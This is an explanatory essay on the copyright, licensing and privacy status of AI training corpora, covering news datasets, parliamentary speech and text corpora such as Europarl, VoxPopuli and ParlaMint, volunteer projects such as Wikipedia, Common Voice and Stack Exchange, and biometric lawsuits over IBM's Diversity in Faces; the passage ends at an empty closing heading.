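Very large corpora usually come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk. Corpus makers cannot ask millions of site owners for permission, and some publish the text without it, licensing only what they added. *Dynaword* (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) gives OSCAR and FineWeb as examples. Their licences apply to the packaging, metadata and annotations, but not to the text. OSCAR's packaging is under CC0, and FineWeb is under ODC-By, an Open Data Commons licence that requires only credit.

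A corpus compiler can honestly license its own rights in the collection, and doing so has some value. Filtering and deduplicating billions of pages takes a lot of investment, which can earn the compiler an EU database right, and the licence lets others copy the collection without infringing that right. Each news article in the corpus still belongs to whoever owned it before. A user who sees only "cc0-1.0" in a search filter could easily miss this.

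The "CC" in CC-News stands for Common Crawl, which collects the articles from news sites around the world. It is sometimes mistaken for Creative Commons, but the name does not mean that anything in the corpus is licensed for reuse.

Enevoldsen and colleagues sort corpora into three tiers taken from earlier work. Users can rebuild a "replicable" corpus, an "open access" corpus is available for download, and an "openly licensed" corpus also permits reuse, modification and sharing. By these definitions, MLSUM is replicable, and the Hugging Face copy of CNN/DailyMail is only open access, whatever its label.

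Danish Dynaword includes only openly licensed sources and excludes any whose redistributor lacked permission to license them. Each licence should also be traceable, meaning that the documentation gives the facts behind it and not just the label. These rules exclude a lot of text. Dynaword has 4.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 26 billion in the Danish part of FineWeb.

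### Journalism under open licences

A few news outlets license their own articles to everyone. Corpus builders can republish those articles, but the terms vary widely between outlets.

| Outlet | Licence | Repost articles unchanged | Publish edited or translated articles | Sell the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Voices, an international network of volunteer writers and translators | CC BY | Yes | Yes | Yes |
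| Wikinews, a news site written by Wikimedia volunteers | CC BY | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Conversation, where academics write for the public | CC BY-ND | Yes | No | Yes, if unchanged |
| ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom | CC BY-NC-ND | Non-commercially | No | No |

*Global Voices* (2019) presents a summarisation corpus built from the outlet's CC BY articles in 15 languages, with English versions of all the non-English articles. The corpus omits images and web addresses, and adds the short descriptions that accompany the articles on social networks and 840 summaries that paid crowdworkers wrote for 738 English articles. Under CC BY, anyone could republish, translate or sell the whole corpus if they gave credit and noted the changes. Since the text no longer contains web addresses, a publisher should keep each article's source link and author in a separate field.

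The same project could do less with articles from The Conversation. The group could post the articles unchanged and split them into training and test sets, but it could not publish a Danish translation or a version with paragraphs rewritten in simpler language. Under a 4.0 licence, it could still make the translation and train on it in-house.

ProPublica uses version 3.0, so even a translation made only for training would need a copyright exception. Its republishing guidelines also tell people to choose stories individually, not wholesale or automatically. It is unclear whether that guideline can narrow the Creative Commons permission, because Creative Commons doesn't allow licensors to add restrictions to its licences. Scraping the whole site would still go against ProPublica's stated wishes, so emailing to ask first seems better.

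Summaries are less restricted than translations. A summary that reports an article's facts in new words uses nothing that copyright protects, so a group may publish it whatever the article's licence. If the summary closely follows the article's structure and phrasing, it may count as an adaptation, which outlets that use NoDerivatives (ND) licences don't allow anyone to publish.

Open licences on these sites also may not cover everything on the page, because photographs, agency material and pieces from partner outlets often belong to someone else.

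### A CC BY summarisation corpus from a commercial newspaper

Suppose a university posts 1,000 articles from a commercial newspaper, each with a one-paragraph summary, and marks the download "CC BY 4.0" without contacting the newspaper. A start-up wants to use the corpus.

The start-up's rights to use the summaries depend on who wrote them. The Norwegian project *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) hired annotators with a background in journalism or media science to summarise 63 news articles. They had to convey the main content but could largely choose their own wording. If the university worked this way and the annotators signed over their rights, its licence on the summaries is valid, and the start-up may copy, translate and sell them as long as it gives credit.

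*NoticIA* (2024) asked annotators to answer the headlines of 850 Spanish clickbait articles as briefly as possible, and encouraged them to quote the article directly where they could. The summaries average 12 words. The university couldn't license a sentence copied from the newspaper, though many such quotations will be too short or too plain for copyright to protect, and Article 15 exempts very short extracts. If the "summaries" are the newspaper's own standfirsts or opening sentences, as in CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the CC BY label doesn't give the start-up permission to use them.

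The start-up has no licence for the articles. It may still be able to train on them under the EU's general mining exception or US fair use, but it may not republish them. The EU exception requires lawful access, and if the newspaper has a paywall, a free copy that the university had no right to post is a weak basis for claiming it. Subscribing to the newspaper and matching the articles to the summaries would be safer, as long as the newspaper hasn't opted out of mining.

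The start-up can't repost the whole file, because it contains the articles. It could publish the summaries, the university's training and test split, and a link to each article on the newspaper's site. It would have to credit the university if the university holds copyright or a database right in that material. If the university had taken a substantial part of the newspaper's archive, the newspaper might have a database right of its own, which the university's licence would not cover.

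### What good faith is worth

Copyright infringement doesn't usually require knowledge or intent, so sincerely believing the label does not make the start-up's copying lawful. The newspaper could still get a court order against reposting the articles.

Good faith mainly affects how much an infringer owes. Under the EU's 2004 enforcement directive, courts must award damages against those who knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that they were infringing. Member states may also let courts order other infringers to hand over profits or pay a preset sum. In the US, an owner who registered the work in time can claim statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work. A court may reduce that to $200 if the infringer didn't know about the infringement and had no reason to suspect it. Even at that rate, damages for 1,000 separately registered articles would come to $200,000.

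The start-up would find it hard to argue that it had "no reason to suspect". The documentation of a news corpus usually names the newspaper, and a professional developer should wonder why a commercial publisher would let anyone resell its articles. The start-up would have a much better case if the university had published a letter of permission that turned out to be forged.

The start-up can't expect much help from the university, because the licence doesn't guarantee that the university owns the rights, though the start-up might have a claim for misrepresentation under some countries' general law. If the newspaper complains, the sensible response is to take down the articles immediately and keep only the copies that a copyright exception covers.

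## What may be done with parliamentary records?

Parliaments publish their debates so that anyone can follow them. *EuroSpeech* (Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) matched about 78,000 hours of speech to text, using recordings and transcripts from 22 national parliaments in Europe.

Corpus makers tend to treat parliamentary records as free to reuse. *ParlaSpeech 3.0* (2025), which presents speech corpora from the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments, cites the data's open status as a reason for using them. Parliaments rarely object, but public access is not permission to republish. Whether anyone needs permission depends on the country and on which parts of the record the corpus contains.

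### Official texts and political speeches

The *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works*, the main international copyright treaty, lets each member country decide how far to protect official texts of a legislative, administrative or legal nature, and official translations of them (Article 2(4)). Countries may also exclude political speeches from protection "wholly or in part" (Article 2bis, as reproduced in IP Mall's *The Berne Convention*). A bill is clearly an official text, but a transcript of the debate on it is harder to classify, because it mostly records politicians who were not speaking for the state.

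South Africa used the second option in full, and its Copyright Act of 1978 gives political speeches no copyright. *WorldSpeech* (2026), a speech corpus covering many countries, cites that Act for its South African parliamentary recordings in Tswana, Sesotho and Tsonga. But the Act protects sound recordings separately from the words spoken in them, so the exclusion for speeches does not by itself settle whether the audio is under copyright.

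Pfisterer and colleagues list a legal basis for each of their 22 parliaments, and the bases vary widely.

| Basis cited | Countries |
|---|---|
| Copyright statute | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Serbia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| Open licence | Bulgaria (CC BY 2.5), France (Licence Ouverte), Italy (CC BY 4.0), Norway (NLOD), United Kingdom (transcripts only) |
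| Law on reuse of public-sector data | Malta, Sweden |
| Terms on the parliament's website | Croatia, Denmark, Germany |

Some of the statutes help a corpus maker much more than others. Serbia's excludes the official materials of state bodies from copyright, so copyright does not restrict their reuse. For Finland, the list includes both a section that excludes official documents from copyright and the right to quote. Quotation normally covers a passage that the user needs for their own purpose, so it would be a weak basis for publishing 1,848 hours of Finnish speech.

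### Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Parliament

German law lets people use much of the text of parliamentary records without accepting a licence. Section 5 of the Copyright Act excludes laws and court decisions from copyright protection. It also excludes other official works that an authority has published to inform the public, provided users name the source and don't alter the text. The printed record of the Bundestag, the German parliament, arguably belongs in this second group. Section 48 lets anyone copy and distribute speeches from the public proceedings of state bodies.

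Section 48 does not cover collections that consist mainly of one person's speeches. It therefore allows a corpus of whole Bundestag debates, but a corpus of one chancellor's speeches, perhaps to train a model that imitates their style, would need the speaker's permission or another copyright exception. Neither section clearly covers the Bundestag's video recordings, which may be why Pfisterer and colleagues cite the website's terms of use for Germany.

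The UK has no comparable exclusion for political speeches. Each House of Parliament owns the copyright in works made under its direction, including recordings of its proceedings, and Parliament licenses their use. The licence text, reproduced in *United Kingdom Open Parliament Licence v3.0* by SPDX, a project that catalogues licences, grants a worldwide, royalty-free and perpetual permission that covers both copyright and the database right. According to ScanCode LicenseDB's *United Kingdom Open Parliament Licence v3.0*, users may adapt the information, and the licence does not affect fair dealing or other exceptions. Commercial use is allowed, and the main condition is a fixed credit line, so the licence works much like CC BY.

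Parliament's audio has separate terms from its transcripts. Pfisterer and colleagues cite "Terms and Conditions" for the UK recordings and the Open Government Licence for the transcripts. The transcript entry looks like a mistake, because Hansard, the official report of debates at Westminster, comes under the Open Parliament Licence. The Northern Ireland Assembly uses the Open Government Licence, as its *Open Government Licence for public sector information* shows. The two licences are almost identical except for the credit line, so anyone who relied on that entry would probably credit the wrong licence.

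The European Parliament uses its own legal notice instead of a standard licence. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Licence notice for Europarl-ASR v1.0* (2021) reproduces the March 2021 version, and the House of European History, the Parliament's history museum, uses the same wording in its *Legal notice*. The notice generally permits commercial and non-commercial reuse if the user reproduces the entire item and acknowledges the source. Anyone who reproduces only part of an item must also give the web address of the complete item.

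That last condition is important for speech corpora because their makers cut hours-long debates into clips of a few seconds. On a natural reading, every clip is a partial reproduction and needs a link to the full recording. The notice also warns that some items belong to third parties or have special conditions.

In December 2024 the Parliament's Bureau, its administrative leadership, decided that CC BY 4.0 applies to the Parliament's open data and that the Parliament may use CC0 for raw data and metadata (European Parliament, 2025). The decision, in effect since January 2025, defines open data as public data in a structured, machine-readable format, released on terms that allow easy reuse. It provides that data which are already public "may" be published that way. A user who downloads a dataset from the Parliament's open data portal can therefore rely on the Creative Commons licence, but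 one who copies video from its multimedia site should still follow the legal notice. The European Commission's *Legal notice* goes further, implementing a reuse policy that makes CC BY 4.0 the default for EU-owned content on the Commission's site.

### Five sets of rights in one speech

Suppose a Polish member of the European Parliament gave a speech in 2010. A speech-translation corpus might contain the Parliament's recording of it, the live interpretation into other languages, the staff's transcript, and a later written translation into German.

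Copyright in a speech, if any, normally belongs to the member who wrote it, though this can differ between countries such as Poland and the UK because each applies its own law. In its legal notice, the Parliament permits reuse and states that rights holders waive the right to be named on material they supply to the site, so a user who credits the Parliament does not have to credit each speaker.

A transcript usually adds little to the spoken words, but it is seldom verbatim. Pfisterer and colleagues had to design their matching software to handle differences between transcript and speech. Where staff have tidied up a speech, the parliament may own some copyright in the edited text, and a licence from the parliament can cover that copyright.

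A translation has its own copyright, separate from that of the original, unless national law excludes it as an official translation. The European Parliament no longer supplies official translations of its speeches. *Europarl-ST* (Iranzo-Sánchez, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues, 2019) reports that many are missing from 2011 and that none are available after 2012. The *European Parliament Translation and Interpreting Corpus* (EPTIC) dates the end of official publication to 2011. Anyone who wants a German version of a Polish speech from 2015 has to make it or find someone else's. The legal notice allows this, but the translator must add a set sentence that names the original and accepts full responsibility for the translation.

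Interpretation is another separate version, often with different content. *VoxPopuli* (Wang, Rivière and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a French speaker who said that the world loses a football pitch of forest every two seconds. The written translation kept the figure, but the interpreter said "every second". The House of European History's notice, like the Parliament's, warns that interpretation is not an authentic record. An interpreter may hold copyright in a spoken translation. Under EU staff rules, the Union owns what its officials produce in their work, but ownership of freelance interpreters' work depends on their contracts. The interpreter's voice is also personal data, which a copyright licence does not deal with.

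Finally, whoever produced a recording usually has a right in the sound or film, even if nobody owns the words. This right is the greatest legal risk for national speech corpora. *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (2024) says its makers chose Croatian, Polish and Serbian partly because the parliaments' recordings were on YouTube. They matched those recordings to existing transcripts from ParlaMint, a large collection of parliamentary text. The transcripts' open licence does not cover the Croatian parliament's video, so anyone publishing the audio must rely on the parliament's own terms or a rule in Croatian law. Pfisterer and colleagues cite the parliament's legal notice.

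WorldSpeech deals with the problem by splitting its release, because some of its third-party audio has terms that do not fully permit redistribution.

### The same debates under different labels

Researchers have built at least five corpora from European Parliament debates, and no two have the same terms. The table also includes two corpora made from national parliaments.

| Corpus | Material | Terms |
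|---|---|---|
| Europarl | Debates and translations, 1996–2011 | No licence; its makers know of no copyright restrictions |
| EuroParl-UdS | Debates, 1999–2017, with details of speakers | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Europarl-ST | Recordings, transcripts and translations, 2008–2012 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Europarl-ASR | Recordings, transcripts and other Parliament text | CC BY 4.0 for the makers' own work; source terms for the rest |
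| VoxPopuli | Recordings, 2009–2020, including interpreters | CC0 for data; CC BY-NC 4.0 for code and models |
| ParlaMint | Transcripts from 29 countries and regions | CC BY |
| EuroSpeech | Recordings and transcripts from 22 countries | A different legal basis for each country |

Europarl is the oldest of the seven, and Philipp Koehn built it to train translation systems. The only text under the terms of use on its download page, *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011*, is "We are not aware of any copyright restrictions of the material." This states what the makers believed but grants no permission. Hugging Face lists the corpus's licence as "unknown", which is more accurate than the "License: Open" in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which documents the data behind a language model. The material is probably reusable because of the Parliament's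 notice, which the Europarl page's terms don't mention.

Universities attached the NC labels. Saarland University's *EuroParl-UdS* applies CC BY-NC-SA to every version of its corpus, and Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, released Europarl-ST under CC BY-NC without giving a reason. The Parliament permits commercial reuse, so these labels can restrict only what the universities added. A company may download the same debates from the Parliament's site and build its own corpus from them.

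Rebuilding the corpus from the Parliament's records would take work. The timestamps on the Parliament's site were often wrong, so Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues used software to find where each speaker began and stopped. They then discarded speeches whose transcripts did not match the audio closely enough, which left 120 of the 346 hours of English. The NC licence protects this selection and matching through any copyright in the selection and perhaps the EU database right.

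Two years later the same university published Europarl-ASR with a much clearer notice in four parts. The Parliament's legal notice covers the audio, transcripts and translations. Text from DCEP, a collection of the Parliament's documents, and text from Europarl each have their own conditions. CC BY 4.0 applies only to what those terms do not cover. The Parliament also licenses its material in two ways. The DCEP conditions grant rights "for research purposes", while the Parliament's website allows commercial reuse of most of its content. A company that needs a document from DCEP would do better to look for it on the website.

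VoxPopuli has caused the most confusion. Facebook's licence table for the corpus, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *VoxPopuli*, puts the data under CC0 and the code and trained models under CC BY-NC 4.0. The repository's general licence file contains only the NC licence. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) cites that file and records the whole corpus as CC BY-NC 4.0. In *LICENSE question* on Hugging Face, a user called phoneme asked which label was right, and a reply pointed to the table. Because of this mistake, a developer who excludes all NC data could drop 400,000 hours of speech.

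Facebook could use CC0 to give up its own rights in the clips, the matching and the human transcriptions it paid for, including 400 hours of interpreted English, but not the European Parliament's rights in the recordings. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Voxpopuli* accordingly lists two licences, CC0 and "other", and refers users to the Parliament's legal notice for the raw data. Someone who saw only the CC0 label would think they didn't have to credit anyone.

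The recordings include committee meetings and other events as well as full sittings. Committees invite outside experts. Their statements may not count as political speeches, and the Parliament may not hold the rights to them.

### What a CC BY label adds to free text

ParlaMint is the best case to study here because its sources are mostly text that parliaments have published for anyone to read. The project belongs to CLARIN, a European research infrastructure for language data, which describes the corpora as openly available under CC BY. B2FIND's *Multilingual comparable corpora of parliamentary debates ParlaMint 5.0* gives the size as more than 1.2 billion words, mostly from 2015 to mid-2022. The corpora identify speakers and their roles, and record interruptions and applause. CLARIN.SI's *ParlaMint 5.0 Release* (2025) adds that, in this version, software assigned a topic to each speech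 and a sentiment label to each sentence.

If a speech is free under national law, the CC BY licence can bind users only where the project itself holds rights. Some of those rights may be weak, because a note that a speaker was chairing the session is a fact, and a topic label that software assigned may have no human author. The strongest is probably the database right, since collecting and checking records from 29 places took substantial investment.

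A company that republishes all the Danish debates with their markup in the EU should give credit. The main practical benefit of the licence is that the company does not have to work out whether the project has a database right at all. The licence is much less useful for the source text, and a careful user still has to check each parliament's own terms.

### Crediting the parliament and the corpus makers

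A user may owe credit to the parliament, to the corpus makers, to both or to neither. The two credit requirements come from separate permissions, so meeting one does not satisfy the other.

Suppose a start-up publishes 10,000 short clips of European Parliament speech with transcripts. If it took them from VoxPopuli, it need not credit Facebook, because the corpus is under CC0, but it should still name the Parliament as the source and link to the full recordings. If it took them from Europarl-ASR and kept that corpus's matching of audio to transcripts, it should credit the Parliament and the Universitat Politècnica de València. If it downloaded the debates from the Parliament and cut them itself, it needs to credit only the Parliament.

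The European Parliament's notice suggests the wording "© European Union, [year(s)] – Source: European Parliament". For text from the UK Parliament, Wikimedia Commons' *Template:OPL* reproduces the required line, "Contains Parliamentary information licensed under the Open Parliament Licence v3.0". Naming a corpus's makers in a paper's references does not satisfy either form of attribution.

Corpus makers can make it much easier to link to the original records by keeping track of sources. Each EuroSpeech clip has identifiers that can be looked up in public lists to find the web addresses of the original video and transcript. VoxPopuli's identifiers give the session's date, type and time, which are enough to find a recording but don't include the link that the Parliament asks for.

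### The EU rules on reusing public data

The Open Data Directive (2019/1024) limits the licence terms that parliaments in EU member states can set. It requires public-sector bodies to let people reuse the documents it covers for commercial and non-commercial purposes. Any conditions must be objective, proportionate, non-discriminatory and justified by a public interest. Public bodies may not use the database right to block reuse or to restrict it beyond what the directive allows. A national parliament would therefore find it hard to defend an NC licence on its own transcripts. The directive does not cover documents in which third parties hold intellectual property rights. It also does not bind the EU's own institutions, so the European Parliament needed its own decision.

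The directive also requires public bodies to offer "high-value datasets" free of charge, in machine-readable form and through an API. A 2023 Commission regulation, which has applied since June 2024, requires CC BY 4.0, CC0 or an equally open or less restrictive licence for most of them. It covers geospatial data, the environment, weather, statistics, companies and mobility, but not parliamentary debates. So no EU rule obliges a parliament to put its transcripts under CC BY, although the regulation has made CC BY and CC0 the obvious choices.

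The directive may also matter for universities. It requires publicly funded research data to be reusable for commercial purposes once researchers have placed them in a public repository, taking into account legitimate commercial interests and existing intellectual property rights. EU research money helped to pay for Europarl-ST, and the corpus's NC licence fits poorly with that aim, but the qualification is broad and may justify the licence.

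In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the directive and move its rules into the Data Act, an EU regulation on access to data. National parliaments would have to apply the same text directly, instead of their own country's implementing law. The proposal would also let public bodies set higher charges and special conditions for very large companies, including the "gatekeepers" designated under the EU's digital competition rules. Such terms would be incompatible with CC BY, which gives everyone the same permission. A parliament that wanted Google or Meta to pay for its recordings would have to stop offering new ones under CC BY. It could not withdraw the licence from recordings it had already released.

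## What do volunteers agree to when their work enters a corpus?

A corpus builder can write to a newspaper for permission, but a corpus of volunteers' work may have tens of thousands of owners. Most of them gave permission by accepting a website's terms, often years before anybody thought of training AI on the site. Those terms differ considerably between the four projects in the table.

| Project | What volunteers contribute | Terms | Who could sue over copyright |
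|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia text | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Each editor, for their own text |
| LibriVox | Audiobook recordings | Public domain | Nobody |
| Common Voice | Short voice clips | CC0 | Nobody |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | CC BY-SA, in the version current when they posted | Each poster, for their own posts |

### Wikipedia

People who add their own writing to Wikipedia license it under both CC BY-SA and the GNU Free Documentation License, an older licence for software manuals. Reusers may choose either, as Wikimedia's *Terms of use/Creative Commons 4.0/Diff* shows. The terms include a reminder that both allow commercial use. According to *Wikimedia Terms of Use* (2023), an annotated reading of the document, volunteers for a charity's website might understandably expect mostly non-commercial reuse.

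Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write, rather than transferring it to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site. The Foundation therefore can't sue an AI company for copying their work. It probably can't opt out of the EU's general text and data mining exception on their behalf either, since the directive gives that choice to the rights holder. Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as a difficulty for a proposal by the legal scholars Kacper Szkalej and Martin Senftleben. They want contributors to opt out and then let AI developers use their work only on share-alike terms, but an article may have hundreds of authors, and somebody would have to opt out for it. A single editor could sue over their own sentences, and the page history would show who wrote them, but few would find it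 worth the cost.

Editors can't withdraw their text because the licence is irrevocable. Under the terms reproduced by Wikimedia, they also promise not to revoke it or seek to invalidate it, even after they stop using the site. Version 4.0 does let them ask reusers to remove the credit where that is reasonably practicable.

US law makes one exception to irrevocability. Authors can end a licence 35 years after granting it, and no contract can take this right away. As worded, the rule covers open licences, so people who wrote Wikipedia's first articles in 2001 could start ending their US licences in 2036. Adaptations that others had already made could stay in use.

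Wikipedia has changed its licence twice, moving from the GNU licence to CC BY-SA 3.0 in 2009 and to 4.0 in 2023, according to Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023). Wikimedia did not have to ask every editor in 2009, because they had licensed their text under the GNU licence "or any later version", and its publisher issued a new version that let wikis switch. About three-quarters of the more than 17,000 people who voted supported the 2009 move. People who wrote articles in 2003 therefore had their work released under a licence that Wikipedia did not yet use, through a clause they may never have noticed.

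### From LibriVox to LibriSpeech

LibriVox volunteers read aloud books that are out of copyright in the United States and put their recordings in the public domain. In 2015, researchers at Johns Hopkins University turned about 1,000 hours of these recordings into LibriSpeech, which became one of the most widely used corpora for training and testing speech recognition. They matched the audio to the text of the books, cut it into short segments, divided the speakers between training and test sets, and released the result under CC BY 4.0.

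That licence covers only what the researchers added. A company that republishes LibriSpeech should credit them, but it could take the same recordings from LibriVox without having to credit anyone. The volunteers who read the recordings could not stop either use on copyright grounds, because they no longer hold any copyright in them. LibriVox could delete a recording from its catalogue, but the copies of LibriSpeech on other people's servers would remain.

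The books are less certain to be in the public domain outside the United States. If an author died in 1960, the book remains under copyright in Germany until the end of 2030, even if it has been out of copyright in the US for years. Neither the volunteer reader nor the researchers could license that text to a user in Germany.

### Common Voice

Common Voice is the project most clearly intended for machine learning. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, started it to collect speech that anyone could use. Volunteers read sentences aloud on the project's website, where Mozilla tells them that people can use the dataset to train machine learning models. The English release of March 2026 contains 2.57 million clips from 99,724 speakers, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

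Speakers give up their copyright under CC0, but most of them did not write the sentences they read. In the English release, 92.9% of sentences come from a source labelled "wiki". Mozilla requires sentences to be in the public domain, but it also offers a tool that extracts short ones from Wikipedia, whose text is under CC BY-SA. The tool takes at most three sentences from an article, presumably because such small extracts should need no permission. That seems reasonable for a sentence like "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney", which states a fact in plain words. However, the Wikipedia editors did not release their text under CC0, so users have to rely on the sentences being too short or too plain for copyright.

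In mid-2025, Mozilla told volunteers that existing Common Voice datasets would stay under CC0 and that old versions would remain on the Common Voice website, while new ones would appear on a sister platform, Mozilla Data Collective. In October 2025, that platform became the only source for all versions, old and new. Downloaders must open an account there and accept the platform's terms. The Hugging Face page for *Common Voice 17.0* now holds no data, and Mozilla Foundation asks researchers who need a particular old version to get in touch.

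In May 2026 the Data Collective became a separate British company. Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced that dataset owners could now vet each downloader and would soon be able to charge for licences, with the platform adding a 5% fee. The platform also offers CC BY, CC BY-SA and licences that communities have written. Common Voice remains free and under CC0, so these options mainly help groups that found CC0 too open.

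The new terms are hard to reconcile with CC0. The datasheet for the English release gives the licence as CC0 but forbids users to re-host or re-share the data or to try to identify speakers. Mozilla Data Collective's (2025) platform terms prohibit hosting a dataset elsewhere unless its licence expressly permits it, which CC0 arguably does. But an appendix that applies on top of every licence bans redistribution with no such exception.

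Mozilla can add these terms without breaking CC0, because CC0 lacks the Creative Commons licences' rule against extra restrictions. The terms are a contract with the account holder. A researcher who downloads the English release and reposts it has probably broken that contract and may lose the account, but has not infringed copyright. Someone who then downloads the copy from the researcher's site never agreed to the contract and may use the clips freely.

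Mozilla keeps a list of people who download Common Voice and tries to reduce mirroring so that it can honour the "right to be forgotten", according to Digital Public Goods Alliance's *MCV (Common Voice)*, an entry that Mozilla supplied itself. When speakers ask for deletion, Mozilla removes their clips from later releases and e-mails their ID codes to earlier downloaders. One developer, replying to Osman's *Regarding the email on Deletion Request* on Mozilla's forum, checked the codes against 1,336 downloaded datasets. Version 16.1 still contained 149 recordings to remove: 27 in English, 75 in Italian and 47 in Russian.

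Those numbers are tiny, but the system depends on every downloader reading the e-mail and acting on it, and people who got the corpus from a mirror receive no e-mail. According to an older Mozilla help page, *Common Voice accounts*, deleting an account leaves the recordings in place. Speakers have to request removal of their recordings before deleting the account, because Mozilla can't link recordings to a deleted profile. Mozilla does not promise to grant every request.

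### Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange runs question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Posters keep their copyright and license their posts under CC BY-SA. When the company announced in 2019 that all posts, including old ones, were under version 4.0 of the licence, contributors objected that it could not relicense work it did not own. It later labelled each post with the version in force at the time of posting.

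Under the site's terms, posters also give the company its own irrevocable right to exploit their posts commercially, even posts they later remove. The company can therefore sell AI developers convenient access, as it did in a 2024 deal with OpenAI. Only the posters can sue over copyright in the posts, because the company's rights are non-exclusive.

For years the company also published a free copy of all posts every quarter on the Internet Archive. It stopped this data dump in March 2023, and contributors asked about it in June when the next one failed to appear. According to DevClass, the company answered that it had paused the dump until it could set up "guardrails" against organisations looking to profit from the community's work. Moderators were already on strike over its policy on AI-written answers. Within days the company promised to restore the dump and never to charge or restrict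 community members, though it still planned limits for large AI companies. *The data dump diversion* (2023) quotes Stack Overflow co-founder Jeff Atwood, who called Creative Commons "part of our contract with the community" and said the licences needed an update to deal with AI.

In July 2024, Stack Exchange moved its data dump to its own site, where each user has to request it from their profile. The announcement, quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024), described the change as partly "an attempt to put commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers" to give something back to the communities. Heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reports that downloaders must state that the file is for their own use and for projects that do not include training a large language model. If they pass it on for such training, the company may refuse them future dumps.

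Some contributors saw this as a breach of CC BY-SA, which forbids a licensee to add restrictions. The company can answer that it holds separate rights from the posters, so it might not depend on CC BY-SA at all. It can also answer that the only penalty in the statement is the loss of future downloads, which no Creative Commons licence obliges anyone to supply. A user who already has the dump may still republish it under CC BY-SA, and volunteers do. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is an unofficial 91.6-gigabyte release with posts up to the end of that year.

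The restrictions still discourage people who have the right to share. The person who published *Updated, Larger Stack Overflow Demo Database* had converted the dumps for other programmers to practise on. They expected Stack Overflow's owner, Prosus, not to approve of further releases and decided not to fight it, although CC BY-SA does not require that approval.

### Rights that the licences leave out

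The Creative Commons licences mostly don't cover privacy and publicity rights, so they don't determine whether a developer may use somebody's face, voice or personal details. CC0, however, lists publicity and privacy rights in a person's "image or likeness" among the rights the owner gives up. Common Voice speakers, who release their clips under CC0, may have waived more than they would have under CC BY 4.0, though it is unclear whether "likeness" includes a voice.

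Neither tool overrides data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording is personal data if somebody could reasonably identify the speaker. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent and, in many cases, demand erasure, and they cannot sign these rights away in a copyright licence. An organisation that has published the data must take reasonable steps to tell others using it about an erasure request.

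Whether the GDPR covers a corpus like Common Voice depends on how identifiable its speakers are. Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the clips as "not reasonably linkable by a listener to any individual or device", but the organisation's ban on identifying speakers suggests that it sees some risk. Anyone whose voice is also in a podcast is at risk, since software can compare recordings. LibriSpeech readers are easier to identify because the corpus comes with a list of the names they used on LibriVox.

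Donating voice recordings has become riskier because speech models can imitate a voice from a short sample. In 2025 the French lab Kyutai asked people to donate recordings for an open dataset, possibly under CC0. Kyutai (2025) warned them that others could use their voices to generate speech they never authorised. Donors can withdraw, and the lab will then try to remove their recordings from its own databases and from any release still in preparation. In its *Privacy Policy*, the lab concedes that it will have "very limited means" to enforce its rules on how people use the voices.

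### Diversity in Faces

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset had copyright permission for its photographs but no permission from the people in them. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a collection of about 100 million openly licensed photographs and videos. IBM's researchers picked nearly a million photographs of faces from it, added measurements of facial features and estimates of age and gender, and offered the result to other researchers in January 2019. They wanted to help developers make face recognition work equally well for everybody.

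In March 2019, NBC News reported that photographers and the people they had photographed did not know IBM was using the pictures. Creative Commons responded that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. This was accurate, but it probably did little to reassure people who had put family pictures online under one of its licences.

Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents, had uploaded photographs to Flickr, including some of themselves. They sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of face geometry. *Class Action Accuses IBM of ‘Flagrant Violations’ of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* describes the complaint against IBM, filed in January 2020. Vance, Janecyk and other plaintiffs also sued companies that had obtained the dataset.

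| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM | Dismissed by agreement of both sides |
| FaceFirst, a face-recognition company | Dismissed by agreement of both sides |
| Microsoft | Won summary judgment, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Won summary judgment, October 2022 |
| Google | Suit dismissed in March 2024; plaintiffs amended it; settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms |

Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits* explains that the two companies won mainly because the Illinois statute does not apply to conduct outside the state. The judge also found too little evidence that Microsoft had profited from the data, according to Law Street Media. Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) notes that both companies had evaluated the dataset but decided against using it. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric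 data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that the original suit against Google had also failed over where the conduct took place.

So these rulings did not decide whether uploading a photograph under an open licence counts as consent to a face scan. It would be hard to argue that it does under the Illinois law, which requires a company to tell people what it is collecting and why, and then get a written release. The plaintiffs' difficulty was where the scanning took place, and a company that scanned the same photographs inside Illinois would have a much weaker defence.

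### Did contributors consent to AI training?

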